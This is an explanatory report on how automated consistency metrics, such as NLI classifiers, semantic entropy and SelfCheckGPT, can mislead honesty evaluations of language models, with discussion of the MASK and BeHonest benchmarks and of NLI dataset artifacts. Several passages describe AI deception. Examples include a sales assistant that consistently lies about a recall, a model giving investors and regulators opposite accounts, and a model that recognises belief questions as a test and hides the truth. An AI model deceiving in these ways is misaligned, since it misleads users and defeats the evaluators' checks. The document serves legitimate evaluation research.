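# How automated consistency metrics can mislead honesty and self-consistency evaluations of language models

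## How consistency metrics work and why honesty evaluations use them

A consistency metric is a program that takes several answers from a language model and returns a number for how well they agree. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Do you remember earlier conversations with this user?" five times, with random sampling on so that the replies can vary. Four replies amount to "no", and the fifth is "Yes, we spoke last week about your thesis." Five replies make ten pairs, and the four pairs that include the fifth reply are contradictory, so the program returns a contradiction rate of 40%. Nobody has to read the replies or know the right answer. The sample code in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) does this kind of check in a few lines, generating five responses to each prompt and scoring how well they match.

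Honesty here means agreement between what a model states and what it believes. It differs from accuracy, which is agreement with the facts, so a model can be honest and wrong. Evaluators cannot read beliefs directly off a model's output, so they look for indirect signs such as self-contradiction. A model that answers both yes and no to the same question cannot be reporting one settled belief both times. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explicitly treats incompatible answers to one factual question as a sign that the model has no stable belief behind them. An honesty evaluation of this kind assumes that its metric tracks contradiction and that contradiction tracks dishonesty.

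Researchers developed most consistency metrics to detect hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported) by measuring how uncertain a model is. This explains several design choices that seem odd when evaluators use the same scores as evidence about honesty.

### Comparing two texts

One way to compare two answers is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) defines these three labels in its instructions to some 2,500 crowd workers. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions, one for each label. For "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true (entailment), "Some puppies are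 running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false (contradiction), because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

These definitions rest on an unstated assumption that both sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat that sank in the Pacific and another about a boat that sank in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Their crowd workers could assume that both captions described the scene in one photo. Five answers to one question mostly meet this condition too, but statements from different conversations may not. For example, "I helped a user with a poem" and "I helped a user with a tax return" conflict only if both are about the same user on the same occasion.

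An NLI classifier learns the labels from several hundred thousand such pairs. It processes the premise and the hypothesis together and produces three raw scores, *e* for entailment, *n* for neutral and *c* for contradiction. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(contradiction) = exp(*c*) / (exp(*e*) + exp(*n*) + exp(*c*))

The other two probabilities have the same denominator. The order of the two sentences matters because "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but not the reverse. Many metrics therefore run the classifier twice, once in each order.

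Another metric is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text separately into a vector, a long list of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) popularized a version in which a network produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages them into a single vector for the whole sentence. This is much faster than using a classifier that needs both sentences at once. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes almost 50 million runs of such a classifier, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time, while embeddings took about five seconds.

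Encoding each text separately is faster, but the network never processes the two texts together, and the cosine only measures how similar they are, with no separate value for contradiction. Embeddings are also less independent of NLI than they look. Reimers and Gurevych trained their encoder on the photo-caption pairs and on MultiNLI, a set of 430,000 pairs from several genres of speech and writing. An evaluator who replaces an NLI classifier with this type of encoder may still be relying on the same sentence pairs.

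The newest option is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to give a verdict. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second. It could reply with entailment, contradiction or neutral. These are the NLI labels, but a general-purpose model assigns them instead of a trained classifier. The choice of judge can matter. In the sample code of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, the model that wrote the answers is also on the panel of three LLM judges.

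### From pairs to one number

A comparison scores only two texts at a time, but an evaluation needs one number per question or per model. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, write the whole procedure as U = F(S). An operator scores every pair among N answers and fills an N × N table, S. An aggregator, F, then reduces the table to a single value, U. Separating the two steps is useful because bad comparisons or a badly chosen aggregator can make the result bad even when the other step is sound.

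The scheme is general enough to cover nearly every metric in the field, including the C score for dialogue systems, which adds up an NLI classifier's verdicts on a reply against each line of a persona description. It also shows how much a score depends on the aggregator alone. The table below applies several metrics to the five replies about memory, assuming the comparison step makes no mistakes.

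| Metric | Comparison | Aggregation | Result for replies grouped 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | Cosine of two embeddings | Average | Depends on the encoder |
| Contradiction rate | Verdict of an NLI or LLM judge | Share of all pairs | 0.40 |
| Contradiction with one chosen reply | Verdict of an NLI or LLM judge | Average over the other replies | 0.25 or 1.00 |
| Number of meanings | Entailment in both directions | Count of groups | 2 |
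| Discrete semantic entropy | Entailment in both directions | Entropy of the group sizes | 0.50 nats |

The third row has two values because some metrics pick one response and compare the rest with it, so the same five responses can score differently depending on which one is picked. If the metric picks one of the four responses that say no, one of the other four contradicts it. If it picks the response that differs, all four of the others contradict it.

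### The SelfCheckGPT score and the missing neutral class

A well-known metric of this one-against-the-rest kind comes from *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), whose purpose was to detect hallucinations with no outside database and no access to the model's internal probabilities. The method takes one response, draws N further samples from the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the response against each sample. The sample is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis. For each pair the score is

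contradiction score = exp(*c*) / (exp(*e*) + exp(*c*))

and the sentence's final score is the average over the N samples. A variant replaces the classifier with an LLM judge and averages the verdicts in the same way.

The formula resembles the softmax above, but without the neutral term in the denominator. Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifier returns raw scores of 0.1 for entailment, 4.0 for neutral and 0.6 for contradiction. The exponentials are about 1.11, 54.60 and 1.82, so the full softmax gives 95% neutral, 3% contradiction and 2% entailment. This clearly indicates that the two texts are compatible and largely unrelated. The *SelfCheckGPT* formula, however, gives 1.82 / (1.11 + 1.82) = 0.62, which counts as a contradiction if the threshold is 0.5.

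The result is 0.62 whether *n* is 4 or 40, because the formula depends only on the gap between *c* and *e*. For a plainly neutral pair, *c* and *e* are both small, so a trivial difference between them determines the score.

The choice has some justification for detecting hallucinations. If a model invents a detail in one biography and no other sample mentions it, the lack of support is suspicious, and a middling score may be about right. Honesty evaluations have a different purpose. If a model mentions its training cutoff in one answer and its lack of internet access in another, the two statements are compatible, and a score of 0.62 misdescribes them.

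Other metrics keep the neutral class. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) uses a "non-contradiction probability", which is one minus the classifier's contradiction probability averaged over both directions. If the example pair gets the same raw scores in both directions, the result is 0.97, close to perfect consistency. The same classifier output therefore leads to opposite conclusions under two metrics that a reader could easily confuse.

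### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's sampled answers after a program has grouped together those with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) because simpler measures treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how consistently the model answers Paris.

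The grouping uses entailment in both directions, on the principle that two sentences mean the same if each follows from the other. The algorithm goes through the answers in order:

1. The first answer starts the first group.
2. For each later answer, the program takes the first member of an existing group, puts the question in front of both texts, and runs the NLI classifier in each direction.
3. If both results are entailment, the answer joins that group. If it fits no group, it starts a new one.

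Including the question matters because the word "Paris" alone entails nothing. Comparing each answer only with the first member of each group saves work. Ten answers need at most 45 pairwise comparisons, and usually far fewer. The shortcut assumes that two answers that each mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that sometimes errs breaks this assumption, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers, though they saw little trouble from this in practice. They labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two question sets. The two-way check was right 92.7% of the time on the trivia questions and about 95% on the reading-comprehension questions, but only 61% of the time on the garbled text that models produce at a very high sampling temperature.

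The last step computes the entropy of the groups. The original version weighs each answer by the probability that the model gave it. Many commercial models do not reveal those probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version that simply counts. In the notation of McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, if group *i* holds a share p*ᵢ* of the sampled answers,

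DSE = −Σ p*ᵢ* log p*ᵢ*

For the five replies about memory, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy is therefore −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Five identical answers would give 0, a split of three and two would give 0.67, and five different meanings would give 1.61.

Small samples bias the discrete estimate downwards. McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from various sample sizes with a reference value from 100 samples and found that they were too low at the sizes people use in practice, typically ten. Meanings that the model rarely produces may not appear among ten answers, so a small sample can make the model look more consistent than it is.

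Semantic entropy measures differences in meaning, including those that aren't contradictions. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". These answers don't contradict each other, but the full date entails the year and the year does not entail the full date. The program therefore put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted that the model was making things up. The neutral pair from the previous example would also be split into two groups. For such a pair, semantic entropy indicates disagreement, the non-contradiction probability indicates near-perfect agreement, and the *SelfCheckGPT* score falls between them for no good reason.

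The method is well regarded because it predicts mistakes. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These results are good evidence that the method predicts arbitrary errors, the ones that change from sample to sample. They don't show whether it can detect lying, and Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not address models that are consistently wrong or that systematically mislead the user.

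### What is in use in 2026

The models tested in the 2023 and 2024 papers are long out of date, but the papers' methods for comparing outputs have lasted much better. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, lists the same three ways described above to decide whether two outputs mean the same thing: entailment in both directions, an LLM judge, and embedding similarity.

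Different methods often use the same classifier. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 2020 language model that is small by present standards, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* uses a DeBERTa-large model trained on the same data for all its NLI-based scores. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, rework the entropy calculation with tools from quantum physics but still group the answers with DeBERTa-large. Hoche and colleagues see a general pattern in which researchers develop new aggregators, for example by treating the table of comparisons as a network and computing the entropy of its structure, but use off-the-shelf operators. In their view, the operator is what limits the methods.

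Packaged software probably helps keep consistency metrics in use. *UQLM* (2025), a Python library, offers semantic entropy, non-contradiction and entailment probabilities, cosine similarity, exact matching and LLM judges through one interface, and each returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. This is convenient, but it also makes quantities with quite different meanings look interchangeable.

Some results rely on a single consistency score. *Preemptive Hallucination Reduction* (Arif, Rabby and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering images before a model describes them cuts hallucinations by 44.3%, but this figure is a fall in the *SelfCheckGPT* NLI score. The test set includes reference answers, so correctness could have been checked directly. Without that check, the reader cannot tell how much of the 44.3% is fewer hallucinations and how much is a change in wording that the classifier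 scores differently.

Other current evaluations treat consistency as a trait of the model in its own right. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses consistency across contexts to measure a model's credibility and compares this approach with two older ones, repeated sampling and paraphrased questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model agrees with its own output when asked to judge it. In one case, a Gemini 2.5 model produced an example about the six-yard line and a list of attributes the example was supposed to have. When the researchers gave the example back, the model judged that the example did not have all of them. The study covers ten models and 3,951 such instances. The model serves as its own judge, each comparison is scored as agree or disagree, and the aggregation corrects for chance, because random guessing would pass a yes-or-no test half the time and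 a multiple-choice test less often. Few of the ready-made scores include this correction.

### Why evaluators want these scores, and how they can be wrong

The first attraction of automated consistency metrics is speed. Hoche and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question, which makes 190 pairs to compare. For a thousand questions, a person who spent ten seconds on each pair would need more than 500 hours. By their timings, the NLI comparison takes a little over a second per question, or about 20 minutes for the thousand, and an embedding model would need around half a minute in total. These times exclude generating the answers, which for a large model usually costs more than comparing them. The metrics also need only text, so an outside evaluator can run them on a commercial model without the developer's help.

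The lack of an answer key probably matters more for honesty. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that works on questions "to which humans might not know the answer". Questions about a model itself are often like this, because there is no reference for whether it would resist being switched off or what it "prefers". Some evaluations avoid this problem by establishing the model's belief separately, as the honesty benchmark MASK does before pressuring the model to say otherwise, but that takes careful design for every question. Asking again and comparing the answers works for any question.

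Two kinds of error can distort the comparison. The metric can flag a pair of compatible answers (a false contradiction), which makes an honest model look dishonest, or it can pass a pair of incompatible answers (a missed contradiction), which makes a model look more honest than the evidence allows. Sensitivity is the share of true contradictions that a metric flags, and specificity is the share of compatible pairs that it doesn't flag. A metric can do very well on one and poorly on the other. For example, a program that never flags anything has perfect specificity but zero sensitivity.

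A small error rate per pair can produce a large error rate per model, because each model is judged on many pairs. If a judge has a specificity of 95% and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the ten pairs among five fully consistent answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With ten answers and 45 pairs, the chance is 90%. Real errors are not independent, since an odd phrase in one answer can cause errors in every pair that contains it, so the exact figures will differ. But a rule such as "flag the model if any pair conflicts" is still unusable at this specificity.

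Averages are more reliable but still mislead when contradictions are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's answer pairs conflict, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 pairs, it will correctly flag 18 of the 20 contradictions and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980 pairs. The reported contradiction rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the flags are false.

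Missed contradictions are harder to notice than false ones, because a low contradiction score gives evaluators no reason to read the transcripts. If an embedding model rates "I would report it" and "I would not report it" as nearly identical, the model under test is scored as consistent on the very question being evaluated. Both errors can also distort comparisons between models, because error rates may differ from one model to another. A model that writes long, qualified answers may be flagged for false contradictions that a terse model avoids, and the terse model will then rank as more honest.

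## What a perfect contradiction detector could show about honesty

Suppose a program could compare any two answers and never make a mistake about whether they contradict each other. Its score would measure how well a model's statements agree with one another, not whether they match its beliefs (honesty) or the facts (accuracy). All four combinations of consistency and honesty can occur:

| | Honest | Dishonest |
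|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia and gives that answer every time. | A sales assistant has instructions to hide a product recall and tells every customer that there was none. |
| Inconsistent | A model gives one total for a column of figures, finds a slip in its working, and gives a different total. | A model tells an investor that a drug trial succeeded and a regulator that it failed, with the same trial report in front of it both times. |

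The detector can separate the rows of this table but not the columns. The sales assistant gets a perfect score even though it lies. This case is realistic because the assistant's instructions are the same in every conversation, so there is no reason to expect the lie to vary. An honest model can contradict itself by changing its mind or by answering two different questions that use the same words. For example, the correct answer to "Do you remember what I told you?" may be yes within one conversation and no a week later. Accuracy is separate from both consistency and honesty, since a model that believes Australia's capital is Sydney and always says so is consistent and honest but wrong.

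A contradiction is evidence of dishonesty only to the extent that dishonest models contradict themselves more often than honest ones. In an invented example, honest models contradict themselves on 10% of hard questions because they are unsure, while models lying under a fixed instruction do so on 2%. A contradiction then divides the odds of dishonesty by five. If the liars instead improvise for each audience and contradict themselves on 30% of those questions, a contradiction triples the odds. A better detector wouldn't change these ratios, because they depend on how the models behave.

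### Errors that a model repeats on every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that don't change when the model answers again. For each wrong answer to a set of science or trivia questions, they drew 15 more samples and used two-way entailment to check whether all 16 answers meant the same thing. If so, they called the error self-consistent. They compared Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

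Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings, is poor at detecting self-consistent errors. Across four models and both question sets, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 when they did not. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors whose samples all share one meaning, and a single meaning has zero entropy. Methods that never compare samples also got worse, which is more informative. For example, the AUROC of P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true, fell by 0.09 to 0.15. A second model was a better check than more samples from the first. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

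The selection problem doesn't arise with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, sampled five answers per question and found that semantic entropy separated Qwen2-7B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of only 0.58, compared with an average of 0.790 across Farquhar and colleagues' mix of tasks. Wrong answers did have higher entropy on average, 0.115 against 0.060, but the two distributions overlapped too much for the difference to be useful. Three other models scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Cho and colleagues attribute these results to models picking up people's misconceptions and asserting them confidently, so that the samples agree on the same false answer. These models are small by current standards and five samples is few, so the exact figure might not carry over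 to a newer model, but the explanation doesn't depend on model size or the number of samples.

A model that confidently repeats a misconception is honest if it believes what it says. But Cho and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on Qwen2-7B's internal activations, and it separated correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers with an AUC of 0.94. The network evidently contains information that its sampled answers don't reveal. That information isn't necessarily the model's real belief, because the classifier learned from answers that people had already labelled. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred poorly to other question sets, with average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66.

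More consistent models can even be less reliable. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, introduced above, also examines physician-validated medical mistakes. Across ten models, the more self-consistent ones repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. This correlation is only weak evidence that self-consistency causes models to repeat mistakes.

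The comparison covers only ten models, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which medical concepts the model got wrong. Leaving out one of the twelve consistency tests also weakened the association substantially. A model that agrees with whatever it reads will also agree with its own output, and this kind of test can't easily distinguish that habit from a firm grasp of a concept.

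### Stable answers that change with the context

Repeating a question only tests whether an answer is stable in one setting. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered with perfect self-consistency, giving the correct answer in all 30 samples. When they added interfering context to the prompts, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt showed other agents agreeing on that name.

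The 33.8% comes from a pilot study, and the main experiments found smaller drops. There, Xu and colleagues also asked about related facts, roughly eight for each original question, and combined the results into a score:

S = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p(target) is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. If a model always gets the original question right but gets two related ones right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √0.36 = 0.6. Among facts with near-perfect self-consistency, pressure from other agents cut accuracy by 23% to 29% for the lowest-scoring 35% of facts, depending on the model, and by 11% to 19% for the highest-scoring 35%. Related questions therefore provide information that repeating the original question doesn't. But the score needs an answer key, and a model with coherent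 but false beliefs would score close to zero even if it reported them honestly, so the score can't measure honesty.

A model that gives in to other agents may or may not be lying. It might have changed its mind, since agreement among several sources can be a good reason to do so, or it might have kept its original belief and gone along with the group anyway. The output would look the same. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to know what the model believed and whether the prompt gave it a reason to believe something else.

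### How MASK brings in belief

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test around this comparison. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with one value left open, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *MASK*, sets out the procedure:

1. The evaluators give the model a pressure prompt, a realistic situation in which a false statement would serve some goal, and record its reply.
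2. Separately, they prepare three neutral questions to find out what the model believes. One asks about the proposition directly, for example "Can living woolly mammoths be found in the San Diego Zoo?", and they ask it three times.
3. If the three replies agree, they ask the other two questions, which approach the same belief indirectly. If those replies fit as well, they treat the belief as stable. Otherwise they record that the model has no belief.
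4. An LLM judge reads the replies and extracts the value that each one commits to. A phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
5. A program compares the value under pressure with the believed value. If they match, the reply is honest, and if they differ, it is a lie. Replies that avoid committing go into an evasive category, along with cases where the model has no stable belief.

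Ren and colleagues considered a simpler design where the judge compares the pressured reply directly with the belief, much as a consistency metric does, but found it unreliable. They also avoided prompts that claim new evidence, since these could change the belief itself.

Measuring a model's beliefs separately from its statements changed the results. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). A benchmark that counted correct answers as honesty would have shown steady progress. Newer models do much better under pressure, and the best on Scale Labs' leaderboard avoid lying in about 96% of examples.

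MASK still relies on consistency, because it uses consistent answers to neutral questions as its evidence of belief. If a model gives the same false answer with and without pressure, MASK counts it as honest. That is correct if the model is mistaken, but not if it hides the truth from everyone, for instance because it recognises the neutral questions as part of a test. For 27% of the private examples, the evaluators ask no belief questions and instead assume that the model believes the relevant facts supplied in the system prompt.

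Ren and colleagues use a definition of lying that also requires an intent to make someone believe the falsehood. They build this intent into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each reply. Whether a reply is a lie is therefore debatable when the prompt openly asks for a false position, as 15% to 25% of prompts do in most categories and about half do in the disinformation category. A model that writes such a text on request has produced something misleading, but it arguably has not asserted the content as its own view.

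The judge is another source of error. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied after it replied to the pressure prompts. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies. This agreement gives the method some support, but it relies on self-reports from the model whose honesty is in question.

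### Two benchmarks that treat inconsistency differently

MASK's main score is the share of examples without a lie, and a model without a stable belief can't lie by MASK's definition. Unstable answers can therefore improve the score. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 86.9 because it lied in only 13.1% of examples, but it was explicitly honest in just 13.9%. The other 73% were evasions or cases without a belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was explicitly honest in 47.6% of examples but scored only 73.4 because it lied in 26.6%. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and Ren and colleagues also report results that exclude examples in which a model has no belief. Comparisons of models on MASK should include the share of honest replies as well as the share of lies.

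Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BEHONEST*, take the opposite approach and make consistency one of three dimensions of honesty, next to self-knowledge and non-deceptiveness. In their view an honest model stays steadfast and does not waver "due to irrelevant conditions". Four of the benchmark's ten scenarios test this:

- Five layouts of the same prompt, with different capitals, spacing or separators. The measure is the gap between the best and worst accuracy.
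- Worked examples in which the correct option is always (A). The measure is how much accuracy falls compared with examples in random order.
- A follow-up question asking whether the model's own answer was reasonable. The measure is how often it agrees.
- A user who asks "Are you sure?" and suggests a random wrong option. The measure is how often the model keeps its first answer.

The first two scenarios compare accuracy rates without checking whether two particular answers conflict, so a model could get different questions wrong under each layout and still show no gap. The third rewards a model that says yes to everything. The last is closest to an ordinary idea of sincerity, since a model that drops a correct answer to please a user is behaving badly. But it also rewards a model for keeping a wrong first answer and penalizes it for correcting a mistake.

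Treating BeHonest and MASK as measures of the same thing is a mistake. A model that gives inconsistent answers to plain factual questions tends to lose points for consistency in BeHonest, but in MASK the same inconsistency can keep it from being classed as lying. Chern and colleagues are still free to define honesty broadly in BeHonest, and users have good reason to want consistent answers.

### Contradictions that one more sentence resolves

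It is also unclear what a perfect detector should count as a contradiction. Language researchers commonly define two sentences as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together, but what is unlikely depends on what else one knows. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) gives the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. The two statements fit together once we learn that she buys it for her coworkers.

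Chan and colleagues tested how often a single added sentence can do this. From pairs that 100 people had each labelled, they took those for which "contradiction" was the most common label. Their LLM judge also called 195 of these pairs contradictory. Thirteen models then wrote a one-sentence explanation for each pair. An explanation succeeded if it did not contradict the first statement and, together with that statement, entailed the second. Success rates ranged from 11% for the smallest model to just under 63% for the best, a version of GPT-5.6.

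These pairs were easier to reconcile than most, because Chan and colleagues chose pairs on which annotators disagreed. On average, only 62 of the 100 annotators had chosen "contradiction", and explanations succeeded less often when more annotators had chosen it. Success is also difficult to judge. Two of the researchers checked 104 explanations and agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. Still, some pairs that a large majority called contradictory can be sensibly reconciled. For example, 89 of the 100 annotators saw a contradiction between a man donating "not everything but a lot of the material" and him donating all of the material. Both can be true if he gave everything he had and the recipients needed more.

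With enough imagination, one can reconcile almost any two statements, so a possible explanation for an apparent contradiction may not be the true one. An honesty evaluation is more useful if it checks whether the transcript supports the explanation. If a model said it had no access to a file and later quoted from it, the log may show that the user uploaded the file in between. The model's own later explanation is weaker evidence, because a dishonest model could invent one.

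### What a contradiction under fixed conditions shows

Most innocent explanations for a contradiction require something to change between the two answers, such as the evidence, the audience or the meaning of the question. An evaluator can rule these out by sending the same prompt in separate conversations, so that only the random sampling differs. If the model still flatly answers yes in one and no in another, it may have lied in one of them. It may also have had no belief and presented a guess as fact, or reasoned to a different conclusion each time.

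Only the first of these is a lie, but they all matter to a user, who normally sees one reply and can't know that the next would have contradicted it. An honest speaker without a settled view would say it was unsure. Repeated contradictions under fixed conditions are therefore good evidence that a model's plain assertions are not reliably sincere, though they don't prove that it lied.

A contradiction is stronger evidence of dishonesty when the evaluator has established the model's belief separately. If that belief is stable and two replies commit to opposite values, at least one of them must conflict with it. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if any of the ten replies went against its belief. GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%. These results still depend on the judge, and counting any lie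 in ten replies magnifies the judge's mistakes, as does flagging a model for any one conflicting pair.

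## Audits of the data that entailment classifiers learn from

An NLI judge learns what counts as a contradiction from labelled sentence pairs, so flaws in those pairs can distort a consistency score. The two most important datasets are SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) and MultiNLI. Bowman and colleagues released SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs based on photo captions, in 2015. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which applies almost the same method to other kinds of text.

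### How crowd workers wrote the pairs

Like SNLI's caption writers, the 387 MultiNLI workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one for each label. The premises came from ten sources, including phone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction. Four other workers then relabelled each pair in the development and test sets, which researchers keep out of training. The majority label, counting the writer's own, matched the label the writer intended 92.6% of the time, compared with 91.2% for SNLI, so the labels in both datasets are mostly right.

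The wording of the hypotheses is more of a problem. On average, each MultiNLI worker wrote more than a thousand hypotheses, and people doing repetitive work find shortcuts. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives an example from SNLI in which the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and the worker's false sentence is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". This is a valid contradiction, but if many workers do the same, the word "not" becomes a clue to the label. Such clues are called annotation artifacts. They come from the way people wrote the dataset, and they reveal the label without the reasoning that the task is meant to require.

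Other habits of the workers also tied particular words to labels. In SNLI, "sleeping" is a sign of contradiction because it rules out almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" is too, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The instructions also seem to have influenced the workers. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

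Williams and colleagues found an early sign of the negation problem in their own dataset, MultiNLI. Negation appeared in 31% of the development pairs, and 48% of those pairs were contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs. The models they tested were slightly more accurate than usual on pairs with negation, and the researchers suspected that the models were using it as a cue.

### Predicting the label without the premise

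A simple audit is to train a classifier on the hypothesis alone, without the premise. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so this hypothesis-only baseline should do little better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues ran this test with an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% for genres in the training data and 52.3% for genres missing from it, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

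*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a neural version of this audit on ten datasets. A classifier given only the hypothesis was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
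| MultiNLI (development set) | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Rules for editing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
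| DPR | Premises with a pronoun filled in | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

Relative to always guessing the most common label, hypothesis-only classifiers gain most on SNLI, where they score about twice as high, and MultiNLI, where they score more than 50% higher. These are the two datasets where workers wrote hypotheses to fit a label, and NLI judges usually learn from them. A high hypothesis-only score can also reflect knowledge about the world rather than sloppy writing. In SPR, for example, many hypotheses state that someone or something was sentient, and a classifier can guess that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. This still doesn't test whether the classifier can compare two sentences.

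Later studies measured how strong and how common the cues are. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for short phrases that go with one label. In MultiNLI, 92.4% of the hypotheses with "There are no" are contradictions, as are 80.5% of those with "refused" and 79.0% of those with "never". When they removed every SNLI training pair whose hypothesis contained a phrase that predicts one label more than half the time, only 4% of the data remained. With a cutoff of 80%, they still removed about a third of the pairs. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in SNLI, all in contradictions.

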